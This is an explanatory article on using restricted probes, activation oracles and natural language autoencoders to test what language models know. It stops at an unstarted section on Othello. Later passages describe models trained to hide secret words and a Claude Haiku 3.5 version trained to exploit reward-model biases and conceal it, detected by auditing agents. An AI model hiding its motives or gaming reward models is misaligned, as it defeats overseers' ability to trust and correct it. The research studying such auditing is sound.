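# Decodability by restricted probes as a test of what a model knows

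## What a probe is and what it would mean for a probe to show knowledge

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of an input from a neural network's internal activity, while keeping the network's own weights fixed. If the probe predicts the property well on new inputs, the internal activity must carry some information about that property. Much of the literature on probing concerns whether researchers can also conclude that the network has learned the property, or knows it.

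### Reading one fact off a layer

As a language model processes a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers at every word, called the hidden state at that layer and word. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, the model produces 29 hidden states at the end of each question, one for the input level and one for each of 28 layers, and each is a list of 2,048 numbers. These numbers result from training, and nobody assigned them meanings.

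Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether the tenth layer registers that a sentence is in the past tense. She collects sentences, labels each one past or present, runs each through the model and saves the tenth-layer hidden state at the last word. From then on the model plays no part, and she has an ordinary classification problem with hidden states as inputs and tenses as outputs. The simplest probe multiplies each of the 2,048 numbers by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and converts the sum into a probability:

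p(past) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w the list of weights, b the constant, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training means adjusting w and b, 2,049 numbers in all, until the labels come out as probable as possible. She then tries the finished probe on sentences that she kept aside. The share it gets right is its held-out accuracy. Accuracy on the training sentences counts for little, because a probe with enough weights can fit those by rote.

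In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) tested whether probes could identify the tense of a sentence's main verb from the output of sentence encoders, networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector. They used 100,000 sentences for training and 10,000 for testing, half in the past tense and half in the present. No main-verb form appeared in both sets, so a probe could not pass by memorizing that "walked" is past. If such a classifier succeeds, they wrote, the encoder "is storing readable tense information". Accuracies ranged from 84 to 91 percent.

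Bacon and Regier (2018), in *Probing sentence embeddings for structure-dependent tense*, questioned whether the encoders had captured the tense of the main clause. In 95.2 percent of the test sentences, the main verb has the same tense as most of the other verbs, so a network that detected only the most common tense would do almost as well as one that identified the main verb. Sentences like "we know who won", with a present main verb and a past subordinate one, would distinguish the two, but the test set contained few of them. When Bacon and Regier probed simple sums of word vectors in four languages, errors tended to increase with the number of verbs whose tense differed from the main verb's.

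A probe learns to predict its labels, so it predicts the property itself only to the extent that the labels are accurate. Conneau and colleagues took their labels from an automatic parser. When one of them checked 200 test sentences by hand, the parser had the tense right in 85 percent. If that sample is representative, a probe that agrees with the labels 91 percent of the time must be reproducing some of the parser's mistakes.

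### Thermometer and craftsperson

In the survey *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces probing to two 2015 studies, one by Arne Köhn and one by Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues. They trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors (fixed lists of numbers, one per word, that stay the same in every context). A year later, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) applied the same approach to the inner layers of image-recognition networks. They fitted a separate linear classifier at each layer and blocked any training signal from flowing back into the network. They compared the probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once without disturbing what they measure.

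In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, the error of Alain and Bengio's probes fell at nearly every step, from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last layer they probed. The later layers gave better predictions even though they cannot contain more information about the picture than the earlier ones. This limit follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, because everything a later layer has came through the earlier ones. Alain and Bengio's explanation is that the network discards information while rearranging the rest into a more convenient form. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion, printed once as an image and once as a page of hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information as the image, but a person could quickly recognize the lion only from the image.

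A linear probe measures how close a network comes to arranging its information so that a weighted sum can extract it. This makes the probe a candidate test of knowledge, because it measures more than whether the information is present. Nobody would say that a picture file knows there is a lion in the picture, but a test that measured only information would count it as knowing, because the file "contains" the answer to every question about the picture.

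Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, instead compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as on the material. A probe's skill comes from its family, the set of functions from which training picks the probe. Linear classifiers form one family. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, form another. They pass the hidden state through one or more hidden layers of their own and can compute non-linear functions. On a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, a linear probe for tense has about two thousand adjustable weights, while an MLP probe with a single hidden layer of 1,000 units, the default width in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, has about two million. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find, for each word, the word it depends on grammatically, using the hidden states of a language model called ELMo. From the same hidden states,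 the simplest probe was right 89.0 percent of the time and an MLP with two hidden layers 93.9 percent.

A linear probe is like a thermometer in that two careful researchers with the same hidden states and labels should get nearly the same reading. Fitting the probe in the usual way is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio point out, so the search cannot get stuck in a solution worse than the best one. But the comparison leaves out that choosing a linear probe means deciding how complex a function the probe can learn.

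### What "accessible" means

People want a test of this kind partly because they worry about AI systems having information that people want but cannot get. Christiano (2020), in *Inaccessible Information*, imagines a model that predicts very well what Alice will say next. Such a model may contain a detailed representation of Alice's thoughts, because her thoughts explain her words. People can check the model's predictions against what she says, but they cannot check what she is thinking in this way, and the model may have no way to report it directly.

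Christiano defines accessible information by two mechanisms. Through direct checking, a fact is accessible if people can check it themselves, given other accessible facts. Through transfer, information is accessible if the simplest model that produces some other accessible information also produces it. For example, the simplest model that predicts tomorrow's events might be a full physical simulation, which could also predict events a month away. Accessible information is the smallest set closed under these two mechanisms. It contains what people can check, whatever that allows them to check or a model to produce, and so on until nothing new is added. Everything else is inaccessible. Christiano presents this definition as informal. Checking comes in degrees, and he calls this sort of transfer "dicey" and does not know whether long-range predictions belong in the set.

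Alice's thoughts meet neither condition, because nobody can inspect them and the simplest predictor of her speech need not print a description of them. Someone would have to add what Christiano calls a "last mile", extra machinery that turns the latent fact into an answer, and he fears that training may instead favour a model that gives whatever answer its trainers will rate best. Later writers have used the term "inaccessible information" more loosely. *Introduction to inaccessible information* defines it as roughly anything a model knows that an outsider cannot reliably learn, so accessible information is whatever people can reliably get out of the model by any means.

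The probe test is an attempt to make "accessible" measurable, separate from Christiano's essay, which does not define anything in terms of probes. One way to connect them is to treat the probe as the final step in computing the answer, with a size the researcher controls. If a probe with 2,049 weights can get the answer from the hidden state, the model had already done nearly all the computation needed.

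However, information can be accessible in Christiano's sense without being decodable by a restricted probe, and vice versa. The tense of an English sentence is accessible to anyone who can read, whether or not any network encodes it. A hidden state might encode Alice's mood in a form that a weighted sum could pick out, even though nobody has the true labels needed to find the weights. Christiano's definition depends on what people can verify, while the probe test depends on how a network arranges its information, assuming the labels are available.

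### The test and its parameters

Belinkov observes that a probing score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the network and the data that trained it. A score of 87.8, to use his example, means nothing without something to compare it with. A test of knowledge has to fix these choices in advance. The following wording is only illustrative. It combines choices that different papers make separately and is not taken from any of the works above.

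To test whether a model knows a property f, researchers choose a layer, a probe family, a label budget, a baseline and a margin. They train probes from the family on hidden states from that layer, using the number of labelled examples set by the budget. Relative to these choices, the model knows f if the best probe they find beats the baseline by at least the margin on held-out data.

The choice of layer is the least controversial of these, though practice varies. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), the probe receives the hidden state at the last token of the sentence, usually a punctuation mark, from one layer or from all layers joined together. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) averages the hidden states over the whole text. A property may be easy to decode at one place in the model and hard at another, so a probe's result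 applies only to the place tested. Researchers who try every layer and keep the best give the model more chances to pass, so they need fresh data for the final score.

Most current work uses linear probes because, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains, they are simple enough to read what a state encodes rather than learn the task themselves. Some work restricts the family further. The probes in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* first compress the 2,048 numbers to 16, which leaves 17 parameters to adjust. Conneau and colleagues instead built large training sets so that they could fit MLP probes, in case the encoders stored a property non-linearly. Larger families tend to come with larger label budgets, since a large probe needs many labels. The words "that researchers find" matter for large probes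 too, because training an MLP isn't guaranteed to find the best member of the family, so a failure may be a failure of the search.

Held-out examples must not be near-copies of the training examples. The chain-of-thought study just mentioned takes many hidden states from each written-out chain of reasoning, and states from one chain resemble each other closely, so it puts all the states for a question in either the training set or the test set. Its probes predict whether a hidden state will lead to the right answer when the researchers paste it into a run in which the model answers directly. For one of its models, only 17 percent of states do, so a probe that always predicted failure would be 83 percent accurate without having learned anything. The study therefore measures how well its probes rank successes above failures, and on this measure guessing scores 50 percent whatever the proportion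 of successes.

Few papers state the margin by which a probe must beat a baseline, but *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* does. For one of its datasets, it requires the hidden-state probe to score at least ten percentage points higher than a classifier whose only input is which words occur.

The result of the tense experiment depends heavily on these last two choices. With a margin of ten points, every encoder easily passes against a baseline of 50 percent, the score for always giving the same answer. Conneau and colleagues also report a classifier that uses only word frequencies and reaches 77.7 percent, mostly by relying on other verbs in the sentence. With that baseline, an encoder needs 87.7 percent to pass, so those at the lower end of the 84 to 91 percent range fail while those at the top pass. A rule that counted the tensed verbs and reported the majority tense would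 score 95.2 percent, higher than any encoder. The right baseline depends on the claim. The 50 percent baseline is enough to show that a hidden state carries some information about tense, but to show that a network keeps track of the main verb, an encoder would have to get right the sentences on which the majority rule fails.

"Knows" is a strong word for what passing the test establishes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, accept probing as evidence that information is present but not that the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) makes the same distinction between availability and causal use. *LUMOS* (2026), however, takes a linear probe's score as a measure of the knowledge a model retains. Changing the test's parameters cannot make it a test of use, because none of them concerns what the network does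 with the information.

Probe results can mislead even when they are used only to test whether a network holds some information. A weak probe can fail even though the network holds the information, because it is in a form that no probe in its family can read. A strong probe with enough labels can compute the answer itself from any hidden state that preserves the input, so its success does not show that the network knows the answer.

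The main fixes each change a different part of the test. Requiring probes to be linear or low-capacity narrows the probe family. Control tasks change the baseline to the same kind of probe's performance on arbitrary labels, which it can only memorize. Description length replaces the fixed number of labels and the passing threshold with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states, including the bits the probe itself requires.

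## Strong probes that compute the answer themselves

A weak probe can miss information that the hidden states hold. Researchers could avoid this by accepting whatever probe predicts best, but they would then learn very little about the network from the probe's success. As Hewitt and Liang explain, when a representation keeps everything in the input, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from it, given enough labels.

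### Why every network would pass

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The hidden states preserve the input. Different inputs always give different states, so some function g turns the states back into the input.
2. The input settles the property. Some function f takes each input to its correct label, as the rules of English take a sentence to the tense of its main verb.
3. The probe family contains the function that applies g and then f, or one very close to it.
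4. Researchers have enough labels, and a good enough training method, to find that function or another that agrees with it on new inputs.

If all four hold, the best probe labels held-out inputs correctly. The network's only role in the argument is to preserve its input. It need not have computed f or any intermediate step toward f, and the same reasoning works for every other property that the input determines. A network with random, untrained weights would also pass the test if it preserved its input.

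Suppose a network takes in a whole number and copies it into its hidden state, one binary digit per component. For 3599, the twelve components read 111000001111. To test whether the network knows the prime factors of the numbers it reads, researchers collect products of two primes, label each with its factors and train a probe. A large enough family of probes contains one that recovers the number and divides it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until a division leaves no remainder. For 3599, this happens at the seventeenth prime, 59, and the probe outputs 59 and the quotient, 61.

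The probe does equally well on numbers outside its training data, so testing it on held-out data would not reveal the problem. Under the previous section's test, the network counts as knowing the factors of 3599, although it only copied the number. A linear probe would have failed here, because a weighted sum of binary digits cannot carry out trial division. If a linear probe had succeeded, the network would have had to do most of the factoring itself.

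How much this matters in practice depends on how hard the property is to compute compared with what the probe can learn, and an accuracy score measures neither. An MLP probe with one hidden layer is very unlikely to discover trial division from a few thousand examples, so decoding factors with one would be a real finding. Tense is much easier, and a large MLP trained on 100,000 labelled sentences may well learn a good part of the rule by itself.

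The argument does not apply to properties that the input does not determine. If engineers train a secret word into a model's weights, no probe, however strong, can work out the word from a prompt that gives no hint of it. Several of the experiments below rely on this.

### The same point in bits

Information theory reaches the same result without mentioning any particular probe. Write x for the input, h for the hidden states and y for the label. A network with fixed weights computes h from x alone, so the data-processing inequality, which limits what a later layer can hold, limits the network as a whole in the same way:

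I(y; h) ≤ I(y; x)

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits by which one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The two sides are equal if the hidden states preserve the input. In a set of sentences that are half past and half present, each label carries one bit, and the sentence settles it, so I(y; x) is one bit. Every layer that preserves the sentence also holds exactly one bit about tense, and so do the printed letters.

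An unrestricted probe has no useful baseline. Every network that preserves its input will do better than guessing, but none can do better than an equally unrestricted probe that reads the input directly, because no hidden state holds more information about the label than the input does.

The word "France", like the picture file with the lion, contains full information about the name of the French capital, but only for a reader who already knows which capital belongs to which country. People who ask whether a model knows the capital of France want to know whether the model itself pairs France with Paris.

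### Using the best probe anyway

Tiago Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, accepted the inequality and gave advice opposite to the usual: researchers should choose the best-performing probe they can find, however complex it is. They treated probing as the estimation of mutual information, which is a difference between two uncertainties:

I(y; h) = H(y) − H(y | h)

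Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and H(y | h) is what remains for an ideal reader of the hidden states. Nobody can observe an ideal reader, but a probe's expected loss on new data, measured in bits, cannot be lower than H(y | h). Subtracting the loss from H(y) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the states hold about the label. Suppose the labels carry one bit each, a linear probe has a loss of 0.4 bits and an MLP has a loss of 0.25. The linear probe gives a lower bound of 0.6 bits and the MLP gives 0.75. Both bounds are correct, but the MLP's is closer to the real value. On this view, the fact that the MLP "learned the task" is not an objection, because a probe estimates the information by learning the task.

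Pimentel and colleagues applied this to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and compared it with fixed word vectors. The comparison is meaningful because BERT's hidden state at a word depends on the whole sentence, while a fixed vector depends only on the word. The first version of the paper covered six languages and found that BERT held at most 5 percent more information about parts of speech than the fixed vectors. The published version covered eleven languages. A small gap is unsurprising for this property, since most words have one usual part of speech and context adds little.

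The argument is sound for mutual information, but it leaves very little of the claim that a model "encodes" grammar. If encoding means mutual information, a sentence encodes its own grammar at least as well as any network that reads it, because a network can lose that information but cannot add to it. Researchers who say that BERT encodes syntax usually also mean that BERT has done some of the work of parsing, which mutual information does not measure.

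*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Yilun Xu and colleagues, 2020) replaces the ideal reader with the best probe from a stated family. It defines usable information as the amount by which access to the hidden states reduces the lowest loss that family can reach. This quantity can grow with processing. A linear probe can learn little about the factors of 3599 from its digits, but it can read both factors from the output of a network that has factored the number and written down 59 and 61. This is consistent with Alain and Bengio's finding that error falls from layer to layer. The amount of usable information depends on the family, so researchers still have to justify their choice.

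### Language models as probes

The most powerful probes of 2025 and 2026 are language models that take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them in words. These verbalizers don't change the weights of the model under study (the target), so they count as probes, but the family of functions they can compute is far larger than that of any MLP in the previous section. Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt named the task LatentQA in 2024. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers for this task on a wider mix of questions and tested them on problems very different from those in training.

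An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target. To question it, a researcher runs the target on some text and saves the hidden states from one layer. She then writes a prompt with the layer's number, one placeholder for each saved state, and a question in plain English, for instance whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. The oracle processes the prompt like any other, except that after its second layer the software adds each saved state v to the oracle's own state h at the matching placeholder:

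h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the saved state the same length as the state it joins. The oracle then writes its answer word by word.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their probe on about a million examples. Some are questions about the instructions behind a conversation, such as what tone the assistant is to take. Others are yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification datasets. In the largest group, the probe has to produce up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that came just before or after the passage that produced the states. These examples can be made from any text without human labels. Training changes only a small set of added weights, and for a model with eight billion parameters it took ten hours on one H100, a processor common in AI work.

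The lossless-encoding argument applies especially strongly to verbalizers. An MLP has to learn f from labels, so having few labels limits it. A verbalizer can already process English and has learned many facts about the world, so it may need no labels for the property in question. There are at least two ways it can give a correct answer that the target never computed. It may recover the input text from the hidden states and answer from that text, which researchers call text inversion. Or it may recover only a name or a topic and supply the rest from its own training.

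### Whose knowledge does a verbalizer report?

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested for both in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information privileged if people can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They studied two methods. The first, a verbalizer trained on LatentQA data, reads the hidden states of all tokens from one layer. The second, Patchscopes, needs no training. It inserts the last token's hidden state into a copy of the model, at each layer in turn, and is scored as correct if any of the outputs contains the answer.

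Li and colleagues first used a benchmark from earlier work on verbalizers, which covers six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the input text and the question, with no hidden states. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer, the trained verbalizer and the text-only model each averaged 64 percent accuracy, while Patchscopes averaged 38. With Ministral 8B, the trained verbalizer averaged 61 percent, the text-only model 68 and Patchscopes 27. The trained verbalizer did better than the text-only model on some tasks, such as naming an athlete's sport (84 percent against 76 with Llama), but worse at naming the country a dish comes from (45 against 58). The Patchscopes figures are unreliable, since running the same evaluation in a different order raised the Llama average from 38 to 49 percent.

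These results leave open whether the verbalizers used the hidden states for anything beyond the text. A high score on this benchmark cannot settle the question, because a model with no access to the target's internals scores as high.

The second experiment tested whether text inversion is possible at all, which amounts to carrying out the lossless-encoding argument with real models. To serve as g, Li and colleagues trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from the hidden states of layer 15. Its reconstructions of the benchmark's prompts from the states of all tokens scored 95 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap in word sequences. The best inverter using a single hidden state scored only 13. A second model then serves as f, answering the benchmark's questions from the reconstructed text alone. With the reconstructions from all tokens, an ordinary Llama averaged 64 percent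 over the six tasks, the same as the trained verbalizer.

For prompts like these, a whole layer nearly preserves the input, but a single hidden state does not, at least for these inverters. Even a poor reconstruction was sometimes enough to answer the question, though. A verbalizer that reads one state has less chance to copy the text than one that reads all the states in the layer.

To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues taught the target facts that the verbalizer had not learned. They invented people, gave each a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on made-up biographies and interviews. In one version, the attributes matched stereotypes about the names, and the trained verbalizer named the correct country 72 percent of the time. On its own, this result would suggest that the verbalizer was reading the target's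 memory. When they shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a target on the shuffled data, accuracy fell to 3 percent. Given that target's hidden states, the verbalizer produced answers that matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned.

A further version uses invented names and invented attributes, so that no stereotype can help. Li and colleagues varied which of the two models had learned these facts. Averaged over the six attributes, their accuracies come to:

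| Which model had learned the invented facts | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0% | 0% |
| Target and verbalizer | 24% | 35% |
| Verbalizer only | 27% | 37% |

The zeros in the top row may arise because the verbalizer can't spell out a made-up word it has never seen. In the bottom row, the target had never encountered these people, so a faithful verbalizer would have scored zero. Instead, the scores are about as high as when the target had learned the facts. Guessing explains part of this, since each attribute has ten or fewer possible answers and guessing among familiar ones would get at least a tenth right. But a researcher who took the verbalizer's answers at face value would credit the target with facts it never had, as in the factoring example.

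Li and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the target's hidden states for 160 of the invented people and tested it on 40 others. It averaged 25 percent, about the same as the trained verbalizer. They consider the probe's successes better evidence about the target than the verbalizer's, because a linear probe has no stored facts of its own.

The experiments used models of about eight billion parameters and mostly question-answering tasks. The low scores also may not be due entirely to the verbalizers. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the dataset and found that target models trained on the biographies answered open questions correctly more than 80 percent of the time but fell to near chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. Facts that fragile may be barely represented in the hidden states, in which case no probe could read them well.

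### Later results and their baselines

Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on shuffled biographies of this kind. The target model's prompt was only "My name is" followed by a name. The oracle had been trained on hidden states from the original model, before that model was trained on the biographies, so neither the prompt nor the oracle's weights contained the answers. For the open models, the oracle's accuracy was about 14 percent, compared with about 5 percent for a copy of the model without oracle training. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35 percent. A stricter baseline would be the trained oracle applied to hidden states from a model that had never been trained on the biographies, because training may also improve an oracle's guesses.

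Another test used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word in 21 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the best interpretability tool those researchers had tried. Across three such tests of secret-keeping, the oracle beat every tool that looks inside the model, and in two of them it matched or beat the best method that only prompts the model. The secrets are not in the prompts, so these comparisons are useful for deciding which tool an auditor should use.

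Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, used text as their baseline and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They gave a reasoning model maths problems both with and without a necessary fact. They found 54 stretches of reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred naturally in both cases, so the tokens were the same even though the model's situation differed. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 pairs and never correctly identified what was missing. The hidden states at those tokens may have barely differed, but the result is what one would expect of a verbalizer that mostly recovers text.

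They also asked about topics that the Chinese model Qwen3 tends to censor, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle gave details that the target had withheld, but so did an ordinary copy of Qwen that was given only the transcript. On some prompts the oracle revealed more when it received no hidden states. It began as a copy of Qwen, so it had already learned the history, and its new training seems to have weakened the censorship.

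In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tested oracles on another task, explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when it read one hidden state and 2.10 when it read the last 50. With the last 50, it outscored a copy of the target that had the full text and the same question. Bauer and colleagues also wrote new training questions that are hard to answer from the text so far but might be answerable from the hidden states. With this and other changes, the score on their own benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. That gain is relative to the earlier oracle, so it measures progress among verbalizers and is weaker evidence about how much of their output comes from the target.

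Natural language autoencoders use no questions or labelled answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, and their autoencoders captured 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the states. Descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens, so they cannot repeat a longer input in full, though they sometimes quoted it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that the autoencoder scores better on five tests of informativeness than it did earlier in training, but they concede that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five.

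The best control for text inversion is to keep the text fixed and change the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this with twelve fine-tuned models, three from each of four base models, trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow" respectively. The autoencoder's describing half had trained only on the original base model. At positions where the three versions of a base model read the same text, its descriptions named the version's secret word 12 to 25 percent of the time. Inverting the text cannot explain this, because it would give the same description for all three versions, and the describing model had not learned which version had which word. Some information must therefore have come from the target's hidden states. The contrast with the 53 identical answers may have to do with the kind of fact. Training a secret into the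 weights can affect the hidden states on every input, while the knowledge that a problem lacks a number may leave little trace at a neutral phrase.

In the most ambitious test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an AI agent investigates a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The researchers trained the model on fictitious documents about the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then taught it to exploit those biases and conceal that it does so. Agents with the autoencoder could find the motive without access to the training data. For comparison, the researchers gave the same agent other tools, including sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a weighted sum of learned features and did not reliably help. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so, as the paper acknowledges, its weights already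 contained implicit knowledge of the documents. This isn't a problem for an auditor who wants to learn the motive, because the copy's knowledge came from the target. It is a problem for someone who wants to know whether a particular hidden state held the information, because the answer may have come from the verbalizer's weights instead.

Rebuilding a hidden state accurately from its description doesn't remove that uncertainty. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a description can contain enough to pick out a hidden state while being wrong about what the state does, because the rebuilding model needs only a reliable clue. In experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, descriptions contained false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat as rebuilding improved.

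Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use text inversion to answer questions about hidden states in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. Their system reconstructs the source text from a hidden state and passes that text to a separate question-answering model with frozen weights. People can read the intermediate text and see what the answer is based on. They report that the system outperforms verbalizers that receive the question together with the state. This result suggests that, on the questions they used, the text accounts for much of what a verbalizer can get right.

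A verbalizer's failure is also weak evidence. In *When activation oracles learn not to read*, an oracle built on top of a model with a hidden word rarely recovered that word. A large family of probes contains many that can decode a hidden state well, but training may not find one. Simpler probes sometimes do better. Bauer and colleagues gave their oracles extra training on narrow tasks, but the oracles consistently failed to beat linear probes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar result from an early autoencoder by Chalnev. The autoencoder's descriptions identified the right hidden state among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same states.

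## Linear and low-capacity probes, and what they miss

The usual way to stop a probe from computing the answer itself is to make it linear. A linear probe takes one weighted sum of the hidden state for each class, so it cannot carry out trial division, and it has no stored facts about capital cities. Some researchers allow slightly more, such as an MLP with a handful of hidden units, and others allow less, such as a linear probe of low rank. Researchers usually give three reasons for the restriction: the model's own layers begin by reading the hidden state linearly, a small probe has little room to learn the task, and many concepts turn out to lie along directions in the hidden states. All three reasons have some merit, but none rules out the possibility that a linear probe will miss something the network has learned or find something it hasn't.

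### How far the reasons go

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer first rescales the hidden state and then multiplies it by matrices of weights. Each row of these matrices computes a weighted sum, as a linear probe does, so if a linear probe can read a property, a single unit in the next layer could read it with much the same weights. After the last layer, one more matrix, the unembedding, converts the hidden state into a score for every possible next token.

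Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that this design forces a transformer to represent communicable properties linearly. They call a property communicable if it recurs across contexts and some weighted sum can recover its value after a linear step such as the unembedding. They prove that, for any such property, one list of weights w works in every context, so the sum w · h depends only on the property's value. The phrases "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" may produce hidden states that differ in many other respects, but if both express the same country, they must give the same sum.

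The theorem cannot show that everything a network uses is linearly readable, because its definition of a communicable property already requires that a weighted sum can recover it. The linear first step of each layer doesn't show this either. A typical layer takes thousands of weighted sums, applies a non-linear function to them and combines the results, so it is effectively an MLP probe. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, also multiplies two hidden states to set how much weight each word gets. Saurez and colleagues concede that properties used in that step may not fit their account.

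Their own experiment shows that a linear probe can miss information a network uses when the network's readout is not linear. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide whole numbers modulo 97, a kind of clock arithmetic with 97 possible answers, and replaced the unembedding with an MLP. The network got about 95 percent of held-out problems right. A linear probe trained on the same hidden states got about 20 percent, compared with about 1 percent for guessing. In some runs, with different random starting weights, the network arranged its number representations in a circular pattern also seen in other work on modular arithmetic, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. Evidently, a linear arrangement can still form when the readout is non-linear, though it doesn't have to.

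This also matters for ordinary language models, because only the last layer's hidden state goes straight into a linear readout. At every earlier layer, the remaining layers play the role the MLP played in the experiment, and they can read the state non-linearly. A researcher who had only the linear probe's 20 percent result in that experiment would have underrated a network that was producing the right answer from the same states.

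The idea that concepts lie along directions has better support, though the evidence is uneven. Saurez and colleagues used the hidden state of a class name, such as "France", as a direction for classifying sentences that describe the class without naming it. They did no training and used no labelled sentences. In Llama 3 8B, the best attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) identified the right country out of five 83 percent of the time and the right emotion out of six 52 percent of the time. Reporting only the best head makes the method look more accurate than it is. Even so, in GPT-2 Small the method got only 17 percent of the emotions right, the same as guessing, while the model's own output favoured the right emotion 50 percent of the time. A direction trained on labelled sentences might have done better than the class name's hidden state.

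The usual statement of the linear representation hypothesis is that a hidden state is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that this is too weak to represent order. If the state for the sequence 2, 1, 7 is the sum of a vector for 2, a vector for 1 and a vector for 7, the sequence 2, 7, 1 has exactly the same state. They propose instead that networks bind each item to its position. The network has one set of vectors f for the numbers and another set r for the positions, and it adds up their outer products:

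f₂ ⊗ r₁ₛₜ + f₁ ⊗ r₂ₙ_d + f₇ ⊗ r₃ᵣ_d

An outer product is the table of products of each component of one vector with each component of another. Multiplying the sum by a suitable vector for the second position cancels the other two terms and leaves f₁, the vector for the number 1. This multiplication is linear, so a linear probe can still recover which number came second.

Zhang and McCoy tested this on small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers. When they replaced a network's state with one computed from the formula and a fitted linear map, the network still produced the right output 99.97 percent of the time. Yet ordinary linear probes were less accurate at some positions in two of the three types of network. The networks did their tasks perfectly, so the information must have been there.

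The remaining reason to use a linear probe is that it has few weights. It has fewer than an MLP, but a linear probe on 2,048 numbers can still fit any labels on up to 2,049 examples, as long as the examples aren't specially aligned. Testing on held-out data exposes this memorization, but a linear probe still becomes more powerful as the hidden state gets wider, and the network being probed determines that width. Researchers can reduce a probe's capacity further by limiting its rank or using fewer hidden units, and Hewitt and Liang measured how well these limits keep probes from fitting arbitrary labels.

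### The product of two units

The smallest example of a property that a linear probe misses uses a hidden state with two units, a and b, each either +1 or −1. The property is their product, which is +1 when the units are equal and −1 when they differ. This is known as the exclusive-or (XOR) problem.

A linear probe would need weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant c that make w₁a + w₂b + c positive when the units agree and negative when they differ. The two cases of agreement require

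w₁ + w₂ + c > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + c > 0

and adding these gives 2c > 0. The two cases of disagreement require

w₁ − w₂ + c < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + c < 0

and adding these gives 2c < 0. Both cannot hold, so no linear classifier gets all four points right. It can get three, for instance by answering +1 only when a + b is greater than 1. Ordinary training does worse than that. If the four points are equally common, neither unit is correlated with the label, and logistic regression sets all its weights to zero and gives every point a probability of one half.

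An MLP with two hidden units solves the problem. One unit computes max(0, a + b − 1) and the other max(0, −a − b − 1). Their sum is 1 when a and b agree and 0 when they differ. If the network itself supplies the product ab as a third unit, a linear probe can solve the problem by putting all its weight on that unit.

The two-unit state contains the full bit of information about the product, but the network has not yet multiplied the units. The stronger probe has to compute the product itself, just as it would have to compute the factors of 3599. This is easy to see with two units, but with a few thousand, we can't tell from a linear probe's failure whether the network lacks the information or holds it in a form like this one.

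### The Othello board

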